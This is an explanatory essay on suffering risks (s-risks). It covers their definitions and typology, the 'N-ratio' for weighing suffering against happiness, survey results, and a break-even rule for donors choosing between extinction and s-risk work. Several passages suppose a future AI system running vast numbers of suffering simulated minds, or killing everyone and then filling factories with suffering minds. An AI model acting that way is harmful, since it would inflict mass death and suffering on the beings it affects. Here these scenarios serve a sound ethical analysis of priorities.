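# Suffering risks and the allocation of resources: how much concern is enough to change priorities

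## What are suffering risks, and how do they differ from extinction?

Suffering risks, usually shortened to s-risks, are risks of events that would cause suffering on a cosmically significant scale. Writers on the subject mostly imagine a future in which humans, their descendants or their machines have settled space. Such a future could contain far more sentient beings than have ever lived on Earth, and some of them, perhaps a great many, might live in misery. The idea developed in the 2010s among researchers on the long-term future, many of them in or near effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or work.

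The idea of suffering risks grew out of an older one, existential risk. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He classified risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group under threat, which can be one person, a locality, or all of humankind and its successors. Intensity is how badly each member of the group would fare, which he graded as either endurable or terminal. A car theft is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal.

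Extinction takes up only part of that cell. Bostrom divided existential disasters into four groups. In a "bang", a sudden disaster wipes out intelligent life. In a "crunch", humanity survives but never develops much further. In a "shriek", an advanced civilisation achieves only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable, and in a "whimper", an advanced civilisation's values slowly wear away. One of his shrieks is a world run by a single selfish mind that has been copied into a computer and enhanced, and he noted that the worst version would be worse than worthless. His scheme therefore included terrible futures from the start, though only in an aside. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of possible definitions, Greaves likewise finds human extinction a useful concept that leaves out some of the cases analysts care about.

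### Where the second term came from

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik (2011) judged that settling space would more likely increase total suffering than reduce it. People might take wild animals to other planets, where most would die young and painfully, as they do on Earth. Scientists might run simulations so detailed that the creatures inside them could feel. He also worried about "suffering subroutines", parts of a larger AI system that work enough like the brain's pain processes to count as suffering themselves. He advised trying to make an intergalactic future more humane if it happens, and leaving it to others to ensure that it happens.

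The short name and the usual definition spread with Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, who credit Tomasik with essentially coining the term. They objected that Bostrom's definition of existential risk puts events that lead to vast suffering in the same class as events that leave nobody alive to suffer. They also objected that many people had forgotten the second half of the definition and were using "existential risk" to mean extinction. As an example, they cited the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which in September 2016 described its subject as human extinction-level risks from technology.

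The complaint has merit. If extinction is the only disaster considered, survival counts as success whatever follows. Many moral views reject that because they rank some futures as worse than an empty one. With a separate term for suffering risks, people can ask how good or bad the future will be as well as whether there will be one. Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), the text of a talk by the researcher Max Daniel, gives a toy example of a safeguard that would help far more with suffering risks than with extinction. In it, engineers can guarantee that any superintelligent AI will shut itself down after a thousand years. This would do little to prevent extinction, because a thousand years is ample time to kill everyone, but it would rule out suffering that goes on for millions of years.

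### Incidental, agential and natural s-risks

Most writers now use the classification that Tobias Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, drew up according to how the suffering comes about.

An incidental s-risk arises when the most efficient way to reach a goal causes a great deal of suffering as a side effect, and whoever is pursuing the goal either doesn't care or won't accept a less efficient alternative. For instance, a future AI system might run enormous numbers of simulated minds to predict how people or rival systems will behave, and those minds might suffer. The closest parallel today is factory farming, where chickens live in miserable conditions because that is the cheapest way to meet the demand for meat and eggs, not because anyone set out to make them suffer. Baumann does not count factory farming as an s-risk that has already come true, because the definition requires astronomical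 scope, which he takes to mean several orders of magnitude more suffering than there is now.

In an agential s-risk, somebody intends to cause the harm. Baumann's examples include sadism, hatred of an outgroup and excessive punishment, but a threat requires the least unusual psychology, because nobody involved has to value suffering for its own sake. For example, one of two warring powers with advanced technology could threaten to create vast numbers of suffering minds unless the other yields, and then carry out the threat when the other refuses.

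Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. If animal life like Earth's, with its hunger, parasites and predators, were common across many planets, the suffering could be astronomical. Baumann thinks this kind is generally less worrying than the other two, since nobody has observed life elsewhere and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale. If humans spread wildlife to other planets, the resulting suffering would count as incidental rather than natural.

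The line between incidental and agential suffering risks is not always clear. Baumann counts a powerful actor who is merely indifferent to its victims as an incidental case. 80,000 Hours' *S-risks*, a short profile from an organisation that advises people on careers with a social purpose, lists indifference to other groups as agential. The difference matters little, but it is a reason to look at the mechanism someone describes as well as the label they use.

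Several of these examples assume that a digital mind could suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls this philosophically controversial and says only that some theories of consciousness allow it. If digital minds cannot suffer, much of the incidental class disappears, leaving mainly the suffering of humans and animals. Baumann also warns that the examples are informed guesses rather than forecasts, and he suspects that most of the danger may come from scenarios nobody has yet imagined.

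### Three standards for "astronomical"

How much suffering does it take? Writers give at least three answers, and the answers differ enough to change what follows from them.

One way to define s-risks is to compare future suffering with past suffering. Daniel's talk defines an s-risk as the risk of an outcome with severe suffering across the cosmos that would vastly exceed all suffering on Earth so far, and Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, quotes nearly the same definition from a later book by Baumann. An outcome can meet this definition no matter how good the rest of the future is, and Knutsson notes that writers on the subject generally count outcomes that mix many fortunate lives with horrible ones, provided that the severe suffering is vast.

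Under a much stricter standard, which 80,000 Hours finds common in conversation, the term covers only outcomes so bad that human extinction would have been better.

Althaus and Gloor proposed the third, which requires the suffering to be significant relative to expected future suffering. The expected amount is the average over all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. If there is a one in ten chance of a future with 100 units of suffering, and otherwise there will be none, the expected amount is 10 units, even though no possible future contains 10. Althaus and Gloor count only suffering that our actions could affect. Otherwise, suffering in some unreachable part of the universe might be so large that nothing within reach would count as significant.

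A hypothetical case shows how the three standards can lead to different answers. Suppose an event leads to a future with a million times as much suffering as Earth has seen so far, and ten thousand times as much happiness as suffering. Measured against past suffering, this is plainly an s-risk. Whether it is worse than extinction depends on how a person weighs happiness against suffering. Someone who gives a unit of each the same weight will think this future far better than an empty universe, while someone who holds that no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering will think it worse. (The next section covers how much happiness people require in return for suffering.) The third standard compares the event with the total suffering expected in the future. If that total is a billion times Earth's past suffering, the event amounts to 0.1% of it, which is hardly significant. If the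 total is ten million times Earth's past suffering, the event amounts to 10%, which most people would call significant. Oddly, on this standard, the more suffering a person expects, the more an event must involve to count as an s-risk.

The likelihood also depends on the standard used. 80,000 Hours thinks it very likely that the future will contain some suffering, and sees a real possibility of vastly more than Earth has known, because there may be many more individuals leading many kinds of life. It guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, much less likely than extinction itself, which is part of its reason for concentrating on extinction. The guess rests on no model, and 80,000 Hours admits that it is hard to know because so few people study the question. Still, anyone who expects a large future to be mostly good will find it hard to dispute that suffering on Daniel's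 scale is more likely than an outcome worse than extinction. Such a future easily meets Daniel's test if even a small fraction of its inhabitants suffer, yet on the ordinary way of weighing happiness against suffering it is still far better than no future at all.

Two people can therefore agree about every possible future and its probability, and still disagree about whether s-risks are likely, because they define the term differently. A worse mistake is to take the probability from one definition and the badness from another. S-risks may be quite likely if the term covers any suffering that exceeds what has occurred on Earth, while the strict definition counts only outcomes worse than extinction. Combining the two claims can make the case for action seem overwhelming even if no class of events is both quite likely and worse than extinction.

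### Are s-risks a kind of existential risk?

Daniel told his audience that s-risks are the worst kind of existential risk. He extended Bostrom's grid, which sorts risks by scope and severity. Scope could now include all future generations and, beyond them, all sentient life in the universe. Severity could now go beyond death, since being tortured for the rest of one's life with no chance of escape is arguably worse than dying in a crash. Extinction removes everything valuable from the human future. An s-risk, as he described it, does the same and also adds a great deal that is bad in its own right, which puts it in the extreme corner of the grid. An encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, takes the same view and adds that a catastrophe can be both an s-risk and an extinction. For example, an AI system might kill everyone and then fill its factories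 with suffering minds.

In June 2019 Daniel qualified the text, noting that whether s-risks are a subclass of existential risks depends on what "curtail its potential" means. Suppose the universe is filled one quarter with suffering and three quarters with happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard humanity's potential as fulfilled, in which case an s-risk has come about without an existential catastrophe. Someone who denies that the happiness outweighs the suffering will say that humanity's potential has been lost. Classifying s-risks as a subclass therefore requires a moral judgement in addition to the definitions.

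Calling extinction a disaster depends on the same kind of judgement. Bostrom acknowledged that his category of bangs assumes it is not worse to be alive than not to exist. If it were worse, he wrote, a collective decision to stop existing should not count as a disaster. Knutsson grants that the deaths of existing people are disasters for those people, but he doubts that the absence of future happy people is a disaster or even a risk. He compares it to a planet that has always been lifeless, which nobody considers an ongoing tragedy. Most people who work on existential risk would disagree, because they see the loss of all those future lives as the main reason extinction is so bad.

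### Why agreement about suffering settles so little

The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, observes that virtually everyone would agree that involuntary suffering should be avoided, other things being equal. But how bad an outcome would be is only one consideration in deciding what to fund. A donor also needs to know how probable the outcome is, how much a given amount of work would reduce that probability or the harm, and how many others are already doing that work. If nothing anyone did could make an s-risk less likely, spending money on it would be a waste, however terrible the outcome. These considerations are missing from an argument that Daniel set out in order to reject: the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks; s-risks are the worst risks; so the best thing to do is to prevent s-risks. The first premise is wrong because it considers only how bad a risk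 is.

This reply draws on consequentialism, as does most of the literature. Consequentialism is the view that acts should be judged by the value of their outcomes. Since nobody knows the outcomes in advance, consequentialists usually compare acts by expected value, the same probability-weighted average as before, here taken over all the good and bad that might result. A project with a one in a thousand chance of sparing a million beings some misery has an expected value of a thousand beings spared, so it ranks above a project that is certain to spare five hundred. Some people distrust the method when the probabilities get very small, because it can favor a project that will almost certainly achieve nothing.

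Knutsson instead starts from the ethics of risk and asks whether the people exposed to a danger have agreed to it, and whether someone else benefits. But he too has to account for opportunity cost, since doing one thing means not doing another.

Marginal value, the good done by the next dollar or year of work, is what matters to a donor, and it can differ greatly from the average. Suppose the first million dollars spent on some danger pays for research that halves it, and the tenth million pays for reports that few people read. The average over the ten million looks excellent, but a donor deciding about the eleventh should ignore it. Conversely, the next dollar may do more good in a cause that looks less important overall, if that cause has cheap and useful projects that nobody has taken up.

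Suppose someone gives $1,000 a year to an organisation that works against engineered pandemics, and has just become convinced that s-risks are possible and would be dreadful. She cares about suffering, as nearly everyone does. But any money she moves to work on s-risks is lost to the pandemic work, and what she has learned so far doesn't show that she should move any. She would also need to know how much more she cares about preventing suffering than about securing the good things a surviving humanity might enjoy, what her money could do for either cause, and whether the difference is large enough to change where her next dollar does the most good.

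## What does it mean to care about suffering more or less?

A donor choosing between work on pandemics and work on s-risks needs to know how heavily she weighs suffering against happiness, and "I care about it a lot" is too vague to compare with anything. Althaus (2018), in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, suggested a thought experiment that expresses this weight as a number. Suppose someone could create a world where X people live in a utopia, all of them kind, intelligent and free of involuntary suffering, while 100 other people are in extreme suffering. The number is the smallest X for which they would want to create this world.

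An answer of 100 means that one flourishing life makes up for one life of agony. An answer of 10,000 means that it takes a hundred flourishing lives, and some people will say that no number is enough. Dividing the answer, X, by 100 gives a rough exchange rate, N, which is the number of units of happiness or other good that a person requires to outweigh one unit of suffering. It is rough because it treats a utopian life and a life of agony as units of the same size, which is disputable.

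Althaus describes the "N-ratio" (N for "normative") in two opposite ways, as a ratio of goods to bads in his summary and of bads to goods in his main text. The two descriptions are consistent if the first refers to amounts and the second to weights. Someone who gives suffering a hundred times the weight of happiness needs a hundred units of happiness to make up for one unit of suffering. Either way, a higher N means more concern about suffering. N doesn't include a forecast, so two people with the same N can still disagree about whether the future will be good if they expect different ratios of happiness to suffering (the expected ratio, E).

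### From equal weight to no compensation

Classical utilitarians, who want the largest possible total of happiness minus suffering, hold the symmetric view: they weigh the two equally, setting N at 1. Moderately negative-leaning people might set N at 2 or 10, and others set it in the thousands or millions. Whatever the number, they all accept that enough happiness can outweigh any amount of suffering.

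Lexical views reject the idea that enough happiness can outweigh any suffering. The name comes from the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Knutsson (2024) describes a theory of this kind by the philosopher Clark Wolf, which ranks outcomes by how much misery they contain and uses other principles only to break ties. *Negative utilitarianism*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a compromise called a lexical threshold view, on which happiness can outweigh suffering up to some amount, beyond which nothing can. One version sets the threshold by severity, so that N, the weight given to suffering relative to happiness, might be 2 for headaches and infinite for torture.

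Very high rates and lexical views often lead to the same choices, but not always. If a future has ten thousand units of happiness for each unit of suffering, someone with an N of 100 will welcome it, and someone with an N of a million will think it worse than nothing. If the amount of happiness then grows a thousandfold, the second person will welcome it too, but someone with a lexical view will still think it worse than nothing, provided that the suffering is of the kind that nothing outweighs.

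Knutsson himself goes further than any of these. He denies that positive welfare exists and holds that the best population size is zero. He quotes a comparison from the philosopher Christoph Fehige, in which a person's satisfied desires are like water in a barrel. A full barrel is the best there can be, and each unsatisfied desire is a glass of water taken out. A life with every desire satisfied is then neutral, and every real life falls somewhat short of neutral. For someone who accepts this, N has no meaning, because there is no positive welfare to weigh against suffering.

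### Arguments for and against very high rates

One argument for giving suffering extra weight is that it calls for help in a way that a lack of extra happiness doesn't. *Compassionate Principlism*, a paper on medical ethics, cites Karl Popper's view that we have no comparable call to increase the happiness of someone who is already doing well, and adds the example that we should feed a starving man before a fat one. But a classical utilitarian would also feed the starving man first, because the meal does him far more good, so the example doesn't show that suffering deserves extra weight. Testing for an N above 1 requires a case in which the suffering removed and the happiness added are equally large, and few people have clear intuitions about such cases.

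A better argument concerns compensation. A patient who has a painful operation gets the benefit herself. If one person is tortured so that a million others can have bliss, the tortured person gets nothing, and it is hard to see what makes up for her pain. Popper, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, held that pleasure cannot outweigh pain, least of all when the pleasure is somebody else's. Wolf's theory likewise rules out creating bliss for some through the misery of others. But accepting the argument in full would count against nearly every large project, from building a railway to having children, because nearly all of them expose somebody to a chance of severe suffering for other people's good. Knutsson accepts the conclusion about having children, but many people would take it as a reason to doubt the premise.

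Critics of the lexical end most often object that if reducing suffering is all that matters, someone who could painlessly kill every sentient being ought to do it. Knutsson (2019) calls this the world destruction argument. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Varieties of minimalist moral views against absurd acts* proposes combining the concern for suffering with rules against violating people's rights or doing harm. This answers the objection, but a strict consequentialist can't use it. A strict consequentialist with an N of 1 has a similar problem, because she ought to kill everyone if a happier population would take their place. So the killing is largely a problem for consequentialism without rules, whatever the value of N. Even with such rules, a lexical view still ranks an empty world above a flourishing one in which a single person suffers terribly, and many people find that unbelievable.

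Knutsson thinks the dispute stems mainly from different judgements of this sort, and he sees nothing wrong with ranking an empty world first. He contrasts two early writers on the subject, Timothy Sprigge, who saw nothing odd in favouring more people as long as they enjoy life, and Hermann Vetter, who wrote that the existence of mankind is not a value in itself. The number of philosophers on each side doesn't settle the dispute either. Toby Ord published an essay against negative utilitarianism in 2013, and Knutsson (2016) complained that it makes strong claims without mentioning publications that challenge them. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* adds that a number of academics have held such views, and that academic neglect would be a weak reason to dismiss them.

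Threshold views avoid the oddest result of a purely lexical view, that one pinprick could outweigh any amount of joy. But if the threshold lies at a certain severity of pain, some finite amount of happiness makes up for a pain just below it and no amount makes up for a pain just above it, although the sufferer could hardly tell the two apart. A very high N that rises steeply with severity gives similar answers in most cases without this jump.

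The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has questioned the intuition that leads people to high rates. Animals and people generally want to go on living even when they risk extreme pain, which suggests that they find the risk acceptable. Suffering-focused utilitarians tend to respond that evolution would give animals a wish to live whatever their balance of pleasure and pain, so the wish is not evidence about whether their lives are good. Christiano replied that our horror of intense pain has a similar evolutionary origin, so the same argument would discredit that horror too.

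Christiano's reply removes a double standard, but it doesn't justify an N of 1, because discounting both intuitions leaves less evidence on either side. A defender can also say that the intuitions differ, since someone in agony is directly aware of how bad it is, whereas wanting to live is not an observation of how good life feels.

### What people say when asked

Most of these arguments eventually appeal to what seems acceptable, so it helps to know what people outside philosophy accept. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with American participants. It gives the total as 5,776 people, but the recruitment figures for the nine studies add up to 4,776, of whom 4,191 remained after exclusions.

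Only the first three studies measured anything like an exchange rate. In the first, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom constantly feel as if they were falling in love, while the rest feel as if they were under torture. They said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that this world exists than that it doesn't. The average answer was about 76%, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. Other participants imagined that everyone in the world alternates between the two states, and said what share of the time would have to be happy. Their average was 75%. The similarity is some evidence against the view that the argument from compensation reflects common opinion, because people who accepted that argument should have asked for more happiness when the sufferers and the beneficiaries were different people.

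The second study varied the intensity of the happiness and the suffering. In the third study, both were mild, and the researchers told participants that they were exactly equal in intensity, meaning that a person who had an hour of each would regard the two hours together as neutral.

| Happiness | Suffering | Happy people required (average) | Equivalent N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like falling in love | Like torture | 76% | 3.1 |
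| Extreme | Extreme | 72% | 2.6 |
| Mild | Extreme | 82% | 4.5 |
| Extreme | Mild | 62% | 1.6 |
| Mild | Mild | 65% | 1.8 |
| Mild, equally intense | Mild, equally intense | 62% | 1.6 |

The last row matters most for the meaning of N. Someone who gives equal amounts of happiness and suffering equal weight might still ask for three happy people per victim of torture, because she thinks torture feels worse than love feels good. When the researchers ruled out this explanation, the asymmetry shrank but didn't disappear. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants said 50% or 51%, which is nearly symmetric. So the average of about 1.5 combines a large group who weigh the two equally with others who require much more happiness.

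Averages of percentages also hide high rates. Someone who requires 50% has an N of 1, and someone who requires 99% has an N of 99. Their average percentage is 74.5%, which converts to an N of about 3, which neither of them holds. The study that equalised intensity used only mild experiences, because the researchers thought those were easier to imagine as equal, whereas s-risks involve extreme ones. Participants asked for more happiness when the happiness and suffering were both extreme than when both were mild, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

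Two further studies asked how much better or worse a world would become if it gained one extremely happy or one extremely unhappy person. This time the answers were symmetric. On a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, participants gave an average rating of 5.06 for adding the happy person and 3.08 for adding the unhappy one. The result held whether the world was empty or already had ten billion people in a neutral state. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may judge a change to a population differently from the population as a whole. Bruers (2025), reviewing the paper in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, notes that these results seem to contradict the earlier ones and that framing effects are hard to avoid in such surveys. A rating scale is also poorly suited to measuring how people trade happiness against suffering, since they don't have to say how many happy people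 would make up for the unhappy one.

The asymmetry reappeared when the populations were larger. Participants compared two civilisations, one ten times the size of the other. When everyone in both was happy, they preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. When everyone was unhappy, their preference for the smaller civilisation grew stronger as the numbers rose. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* takes this as a sign that the public, on average, would prioritise preventing vast suffering. That may be right, but participants also became less favourable towards very large populations of people who were neither happy nor unhappy, and several mentioned overcrowding although the instructions had ruled it out. The gap between the happy and unhappy cases remained after the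 researchers allowed for this, but they could not tell whether participants gave suffering more moral weight or just pictured it as more intense.

The last three studies raise a more basic doubt. An exchange rate is useful for comparing whole futures only if people add up happiness and suffering, and many participants looked at the average instead. Participants preferred 4,000 people at a happiness level of 60 to 6,000 at a level of 40, and only 47% of them could say that the totals were equal. They were roughly indifferent between 1,000 people at level 100 and 100,000 at level 70. In the final study, they tended to prefer a world of 1,000 people in the worst suffering imaginable plus another 1,000 in slightly milder suffering to a world with only the first 1,000, because the addition improves the average. Participants paid more attention to totals when they were told to reflect. Applying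 an N of 3 from the first study across a galaxy assumes that people add up happiness and suffering, which these participants mostly didn't do.

### Wording and the missing unit

The amount of happiness people require to outweigh suffering can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Caviola and colleagues report that people required more happiness when asked whether they would push a button to create a world than when asked only whether the world was good. In one pilot with 172 participants, the median person wanted 1,000 generally happy people for 10 who generally suffer. An older pilot by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, with only 14 participants, asked about a button that gives one person a minute of intense pain and other people similarly intense pleasure. Nobody would press it for ten minutes of pleasure. When the pleasure went to one other person, the lowest acceptable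 amount was 800 minutes. When it was spread across several people at one minute each, all but one participant said that no number of people would be enough. Part of the difference between judging a world and creating it must come from reluctance to cause harm, which is separate from how bad the resulting world is.

Personal rates vary even more. *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says its writer would accept a second of extreme suffering in exchange for ten years of extreme bliss, or about 300 million to 1, and calls the figure "highly unstable". Another participant thought three hours of life would be plenty in return for an hour of the worst suffering they had known. Two self-selected forum users are not evidence about people in general, but they show how far apart thoughtful answers can be. They were also answering different questions, since the second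 exchange was for time alive rather than bliss.

*Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* (Myers, Preston and Sanborn, 2025) reports three studies with 472 participants, who judged torturing an animal to be worse than killing it. For humans, the difference was much smaller or reversed. Someone can therefore require a lot of happiness to make up for suffering and still think death is worse. We can't infer from N alone how such a person would compare an s-risk with the deaths of everyone now alive.

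Even one person may trade happiness against different kinds of suffering at different rates. Althaus imagines Anna, who would accept a minute of torture only in return for many years of flourishing, but would accept a week of depression for one hour of flourishing. If "many years" means ten, her N is over five million for torture and less than a hundredth for depression. He proposed giving a few hundred effective altruists thirty different dilemmas and checking whether those who demand a lot of happiness in some also demand a lot in the others. If they don't, there is no general N to measure, and each kind of suffering needs its own rate.

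Knutsson points out that "equal weight" would be easy to define if happiness and suffering were measurable on one scale with a true zero, as lengths are, but that it is highly controversial whether they are. Without such a scale, a symmetric view is as hard to define as a negative-leaning one. Suppose one person says that torture is ten times as intense as bliss and that equal intensities count equally, while another says that the two are equally intense but that suffering counts ten times as much. They will make the same choices, and there may be no way to measure which of them has the higher N.

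This problem is less serious for allocating money, because a donor chooses between outcomes and can compare them without units. She can ask how many lives of a described kind would make up for a described torment. Althaus recommends this, since he too doubts that objective units exist. But she has to use the same descriptions throughout. If she sets her N by comparing torture with utopia, and then borrows someone else's estimate that the future will hold a thousand times as much happiness as suffering, the two numbers may not refer to the same things, and she learns nothing by comparing them.

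The Unjournal's *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025) raises a different objection, that surveys about happiness and suffering leave out much of what makes a life go well. The definition of N can accommodate this because it allows for goods such as knowledge or friendship, though each added good makes the trade harder to judge. Althaus concedes that many people would more or less make their numbers up, but replies that making up numbers and reasoning from them is often better than making up the whole decision. He is probably right for someone whose answers range from a million to a billion, since they would likely set the same priorities anywhere in that range. The defence is weaker for someone whose answer changes from 2 to 200 within a week, since those answers could lead to different priorities.

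### Weight, confidence and feeling

People who say they care a lot about suffering may mean that they are confident in a suffering-focused view, that the thought of suffering upsets them, or that they give suffering a high weight, and N refers only to that weight.

Concern about suffering can also depend on how confident someone is in a moral view, which can be expressed as a probability. Suppose one person is certain that N, the amount of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering, is 10. Another thinks there is a 90% chance that N should be 1 and a 10% chance that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. Both might call themselves moderately worried about suffering, but only the first can say exactly which futures she would accept. The second must first decide how to act on a view she thinks is probably false, which is the problem of moral uncertainty. Averaging the possible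 values of N doesn't help her, because any chance that N is infinite makes the average infinite.

The strength of a person's feelings about suffering can be a misleading guide to how much weight they give it. One reader of the LessWrong post wrote that past trauma connected with pain made s-risks so frightening that they avoided the subject. That fear doesn't show how much happiness the reader would require in return for suffering. Someone else might hold a lexical view quite calmly, having been persuaded by the argument from compensation. Feelings also change faster than considered judgements. Althaus expects many people's rates to shift over weeks or years, partly with mood and partly because they have thought further. A donor who has just read a vivid account of torture could answer Althaus's question again a month later, before moving any money, to find out whether mood or further thought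 has changed her answer.

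## When is a small degree of concern too small to move resources?

Suppose the donor who gives $1,000 a year to pandemic work decides that she would want ten happy lives in return for each life of agony. If she is a consequentialist, this concern alone gives her no reason to move even $50 of the thousand to work on s-risks. It raises the value she places on s-risk work, but perhaps not above that of the pandemic work. If a dollar would do only a tenth as much good in s-risk work, moving $50 would do less good than leaving it where it is, just as moving the whole $1,000 would.

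### The break-even rule

Let G be the value of a good future, and set the value of extinction at 0. An s-risk outcome that contains S units of suffering and nothing good is worth minus N times S, since N is the number of units of happiness she requires for each unit of suffering. If humanity dies out instead of having the good future, the loss is G. If the s-risk outcome happens instead, G is lost too, and there is suffering worth N·S on top. The total loss is G + N·S, and dividing by G gives the number of times worse it is than extinction:

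b = 1 + N·S/G

If the s-risk outcome contains as much suffering as the good future would contain happiness, S equals G. For someone with an N of 1, b is then 2, so she thinks the s-risk outcome is twice as great a loss as extinction.

Next she needs to know how much good a dollar does on each problem. Suppose a dollar spent on either one removes a tiny fraction of the risk. Its value is then the probability of the disaster, times the fraction removed, times the loss if the disaster happens. If extinction is P times as probable as the s-risk outcome, and a dollar removes T times as large a fraction of the extinction risk, then a dollar of s-risk work does b/(P × T) times as much good as a dollar of extinction work. The break-even point is b = P × T. If b is lower, she has no reason to move money to s-risks, even if her concern is sincere.

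This calculation sets extinction at 0, which ignores the deaths of everyone now alive. Many s-risk outcomes would also contain happiness, and H units of it would reduce b to 1 + (N·S − H)/G, which can be less than 1. Preventing an s-risk might also leave an empty universe instead of a good future, in which case the gain is only N·S. If S = G, this halves the value of s-risk work for someone with an N of 1 but hardly changes it for someone with an N of 1,000. The calculation also treats G as fixed, although any real future would contain some suffering, so someone with a higher N would value it less.

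### The claim that s-risks are a million times worse

In the LessWrong discussion of Daniel's 2017 talk, one participant argued that an s-risk outcome could be "more than a million times worse" than an existential catastrophe without being a million times less likely, so people should focus on s-risks. This participant had previously ignored s-risks because they seemed much less likely than extinction, but concluded that low probability alone didn't justify ignoring them.

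Paul Christiano replied that he didn't believe the figure of a million, but that anyone who did should be concerned mostly with s-risks. He guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less probable, and that the available ways of working on them were perhaps 10 times less effective. He gave no model for either number. His second guess adds tractability to the participant's comparison, which had covered only badness and probability.

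His guesses imply a break-even point, though he didn't calculate it. P is 100 and T is 10, so s-risk work and extinction work do equal good per dollar when b is 1,000. If S equals G, that requires an N of 999. Someone with an N of 1 has a b of 2, so by her values a dollar of s-risk work does 0.2% as much good as a dollar of extinction work. With an N of 3, close to the average that Caviola and colleagues found when they asked about love and torture, it does 0.4% as much, and with an N of 100, about a tenth as much. If b really is a million, s-risk work does 1,000 times as much good per dollar.

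We chose S = G because a future full of what Christiano called "optimized suffering" could plausibly contain as much suffering as a very good future contains happiness. The term roughly means suffering that a powerful agent produces as efficiently as it can. Christiano's factor of 100 probably refers to this kind, since he thought that even someone who cares only about suffering should disregard unoptimised suffering. He also thought that most of the scenarios in the talk were unlikely to lead to optimised suffering, and conflict was the only specific route that made sense to him.

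Incidental suffering is probably more likely than optimised suffering, but the same resources would produce much less of it. If it is ten times as likely and a thousandth as large, the break-even b falls to 100, but the N needed to reach it rises from 999 to 99,000 because S is now only a thousandth of G. Anyone who uses the higher probability also has to use the smaller amount of suffering.

Lukas Gloor, who co-wrote the 2016 essay on reducing astronomical suffering, said in the same discussion that he was confident in putting s-risks first only if one values reducing suffering much more than promoting happiness. He expected most of the suffering in bad futures to be accidental and comparatively unoptimised.

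### Could b be a million?

N and S/G enter the formula only as a product, so b can reach a million through a moral judgement, a factual one or a mixture. If N is 1,000, for instance, the s-risk outcome would have to contain about 1,000 times as much suffering as the good future contains happiness for b to be a million.

The participant who proposed the figure relied mainly on the factual claim that suffering is much easier to produce than anything people would call a good life. Pain requires only a mind in a certain state, while human values also seem to concern the world outside the mind. Wei Dai, another participant, objected that something can be harder to achieve without having a lower maximum, since the extra ingredients of a good life might be complicated but require little matter or energy.

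Another reply was that evolution explains why pain is currently easier to produce than comparable pleasure. Because animals look for shortcuts to pleasure but never to pain, natural selection has protected the pleasure system with limits such as boredom and satiety. Someone with fine control over a nervous system, or a digital version of one, could perhaps create pleasures that people would accept as an even trade for the worst pains. The first participant answered that minds built for such pleasures might seem too inhuman to value fully, and that discounting their happiness would bring back the asymmetry between pain and pleasure.

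I doubt that anyone can now settle whether good things can be produced as efficiently as bad ones, but the uncertainty is a strong reason against using a figure of a million. Christiano put the chance that they can at more than 25%. Suppose the chance is exactly 25%, N is 1, and an s-risk outcome contains a million units of suffering. If good things can be produced as efficiently, a good future is also worth a million units, and b is 2. If they can't, suppose a good future is worth only one unit, so b is about a million. The average of b, weighted by these chances, is about 750,000.

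But that average is the wrong number to use. A donor should compare the expected losses, which are about 1.25 million units for the s-risk outcome and 250,000 for extinction. The s-risk outcome is therefore only about five times as bad in expectation. Even if the chance of efficient happiness is only 1%, the ratio is about 101. It reaches the break-even point of 1,000 only when the chance falls to about 0.1%. (The method works here because both cases use the same N and the same units. It doesn't carry over directly to someone who is unsure what N should be.)

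### Why a little concern doesn't justify a little money

With constant returns, each dollar in a cause does as much good as the one before. The best allocation then puts everything into one cause, even for someone who controls the entire budget. On Christiano's guesses, a planner with an N of 100 spends everything on extinction, and so does one with an N of 998. At 1,000 the whole budget moves to s-risks. But a wrong choice near this break-even point loses little, because a dollar does almost the same good in either cause. A planner with an N of 900 who wrongly chooses s-risks loses about 10% of the good she could have done.

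Small donors face the same choice even when returns diminish, as the economist Steven Landsburg (1997) argued in *Giving your all*. If the good that charities do depends on their total funds, a small gift barely changes those totals, so the marginal value of money at each charity stays nearly constant. The gift therefore does the most good when all of it goes to the charity with the highest marginal value. *The one charity theorem*, a short blog post with a similar proof, adds that splitting the gift would do equally well only if there were an exact tie for the highest value, which is overwhelmingly unlikely.

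Landsburg also gives a non-mathematical example, in which someone plans to support both CARE and the American Cancer Society and decides to give to CARE first. She wouldn't change her mind if she learned that a stranger had just given to CARE. Her own first gift changes CARE's needs no more than the stranger's did, so her second gift should go to CARE too.

Landsburg accepts that a donor who cares about what she herself gives, for instance because she enjoys being thanked, may well want to support several charities. The pandemic donor might likewise find the $50 for s-risks worthwhile as a way of expressing what she cares about. But she would then be giving it partly for her own sake, and she shouldn't count it as the best way to help others.

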